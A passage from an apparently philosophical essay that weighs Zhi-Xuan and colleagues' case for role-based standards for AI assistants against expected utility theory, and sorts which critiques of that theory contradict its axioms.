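People may fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that designers can use rules that people would agree to, that people can run separate systems when the systems barely affect anyone else, and that agreeing on rules is easier than agreeing on a ranking of all outcomes. The last point is persuasive, since people who want very different things from life follow the same traffic laws. The first is weaker, because someone has to decide what others would agree to, and the answer may depend on how much bargaining power each person starts with.

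Rules can also conflict. A reviewer who suspects, but does not know, that a paper's data are false has a duty to keep the paper confidential and a duty to report fraud. An assistant in that position has to weigh the harm of breaking confidence against the chance of exposing fraud. If it made all such decisions in a way that satisfied the four axioms, it would be maximising the expected value of a function that scores broken rules. Role-based standards would then change what the function measures, but the assistant would still be maximising expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can resist this conclusion only by leaving some conflicts unranked, perhaps by having the assistant refer them to a person.

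A defender of preferences might add that people want fair rules because such rules serve their preferences better than direct maximisation would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that one could justify their proposal by its consequences but prefer to base it on fair agreement, which doesn't require a universal account of which consequences are better. The two sides could therefore recommend the same assistant for different reasons.

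### What the complaints apply to

Only the claim that some values can't be compared contradicts an assumption of the theorem (completeness). Anderson's point about different ways of valuing and Sen's about rules and shared goals concern reasons that a utility function isn't meant to describe, so they are objections to treating the function as a full explanation of what people do. The charge of selfishness applies to economists who add that people pursue only their own welfare, and Sen's charge about welfare applies to those who infer welfare from choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' case for role-based standards applies to designers who make a user's preferences the goal of a system. Rudner and Winsberg use the theory to show how values enter scientific findings, so they aren't objecting to it.
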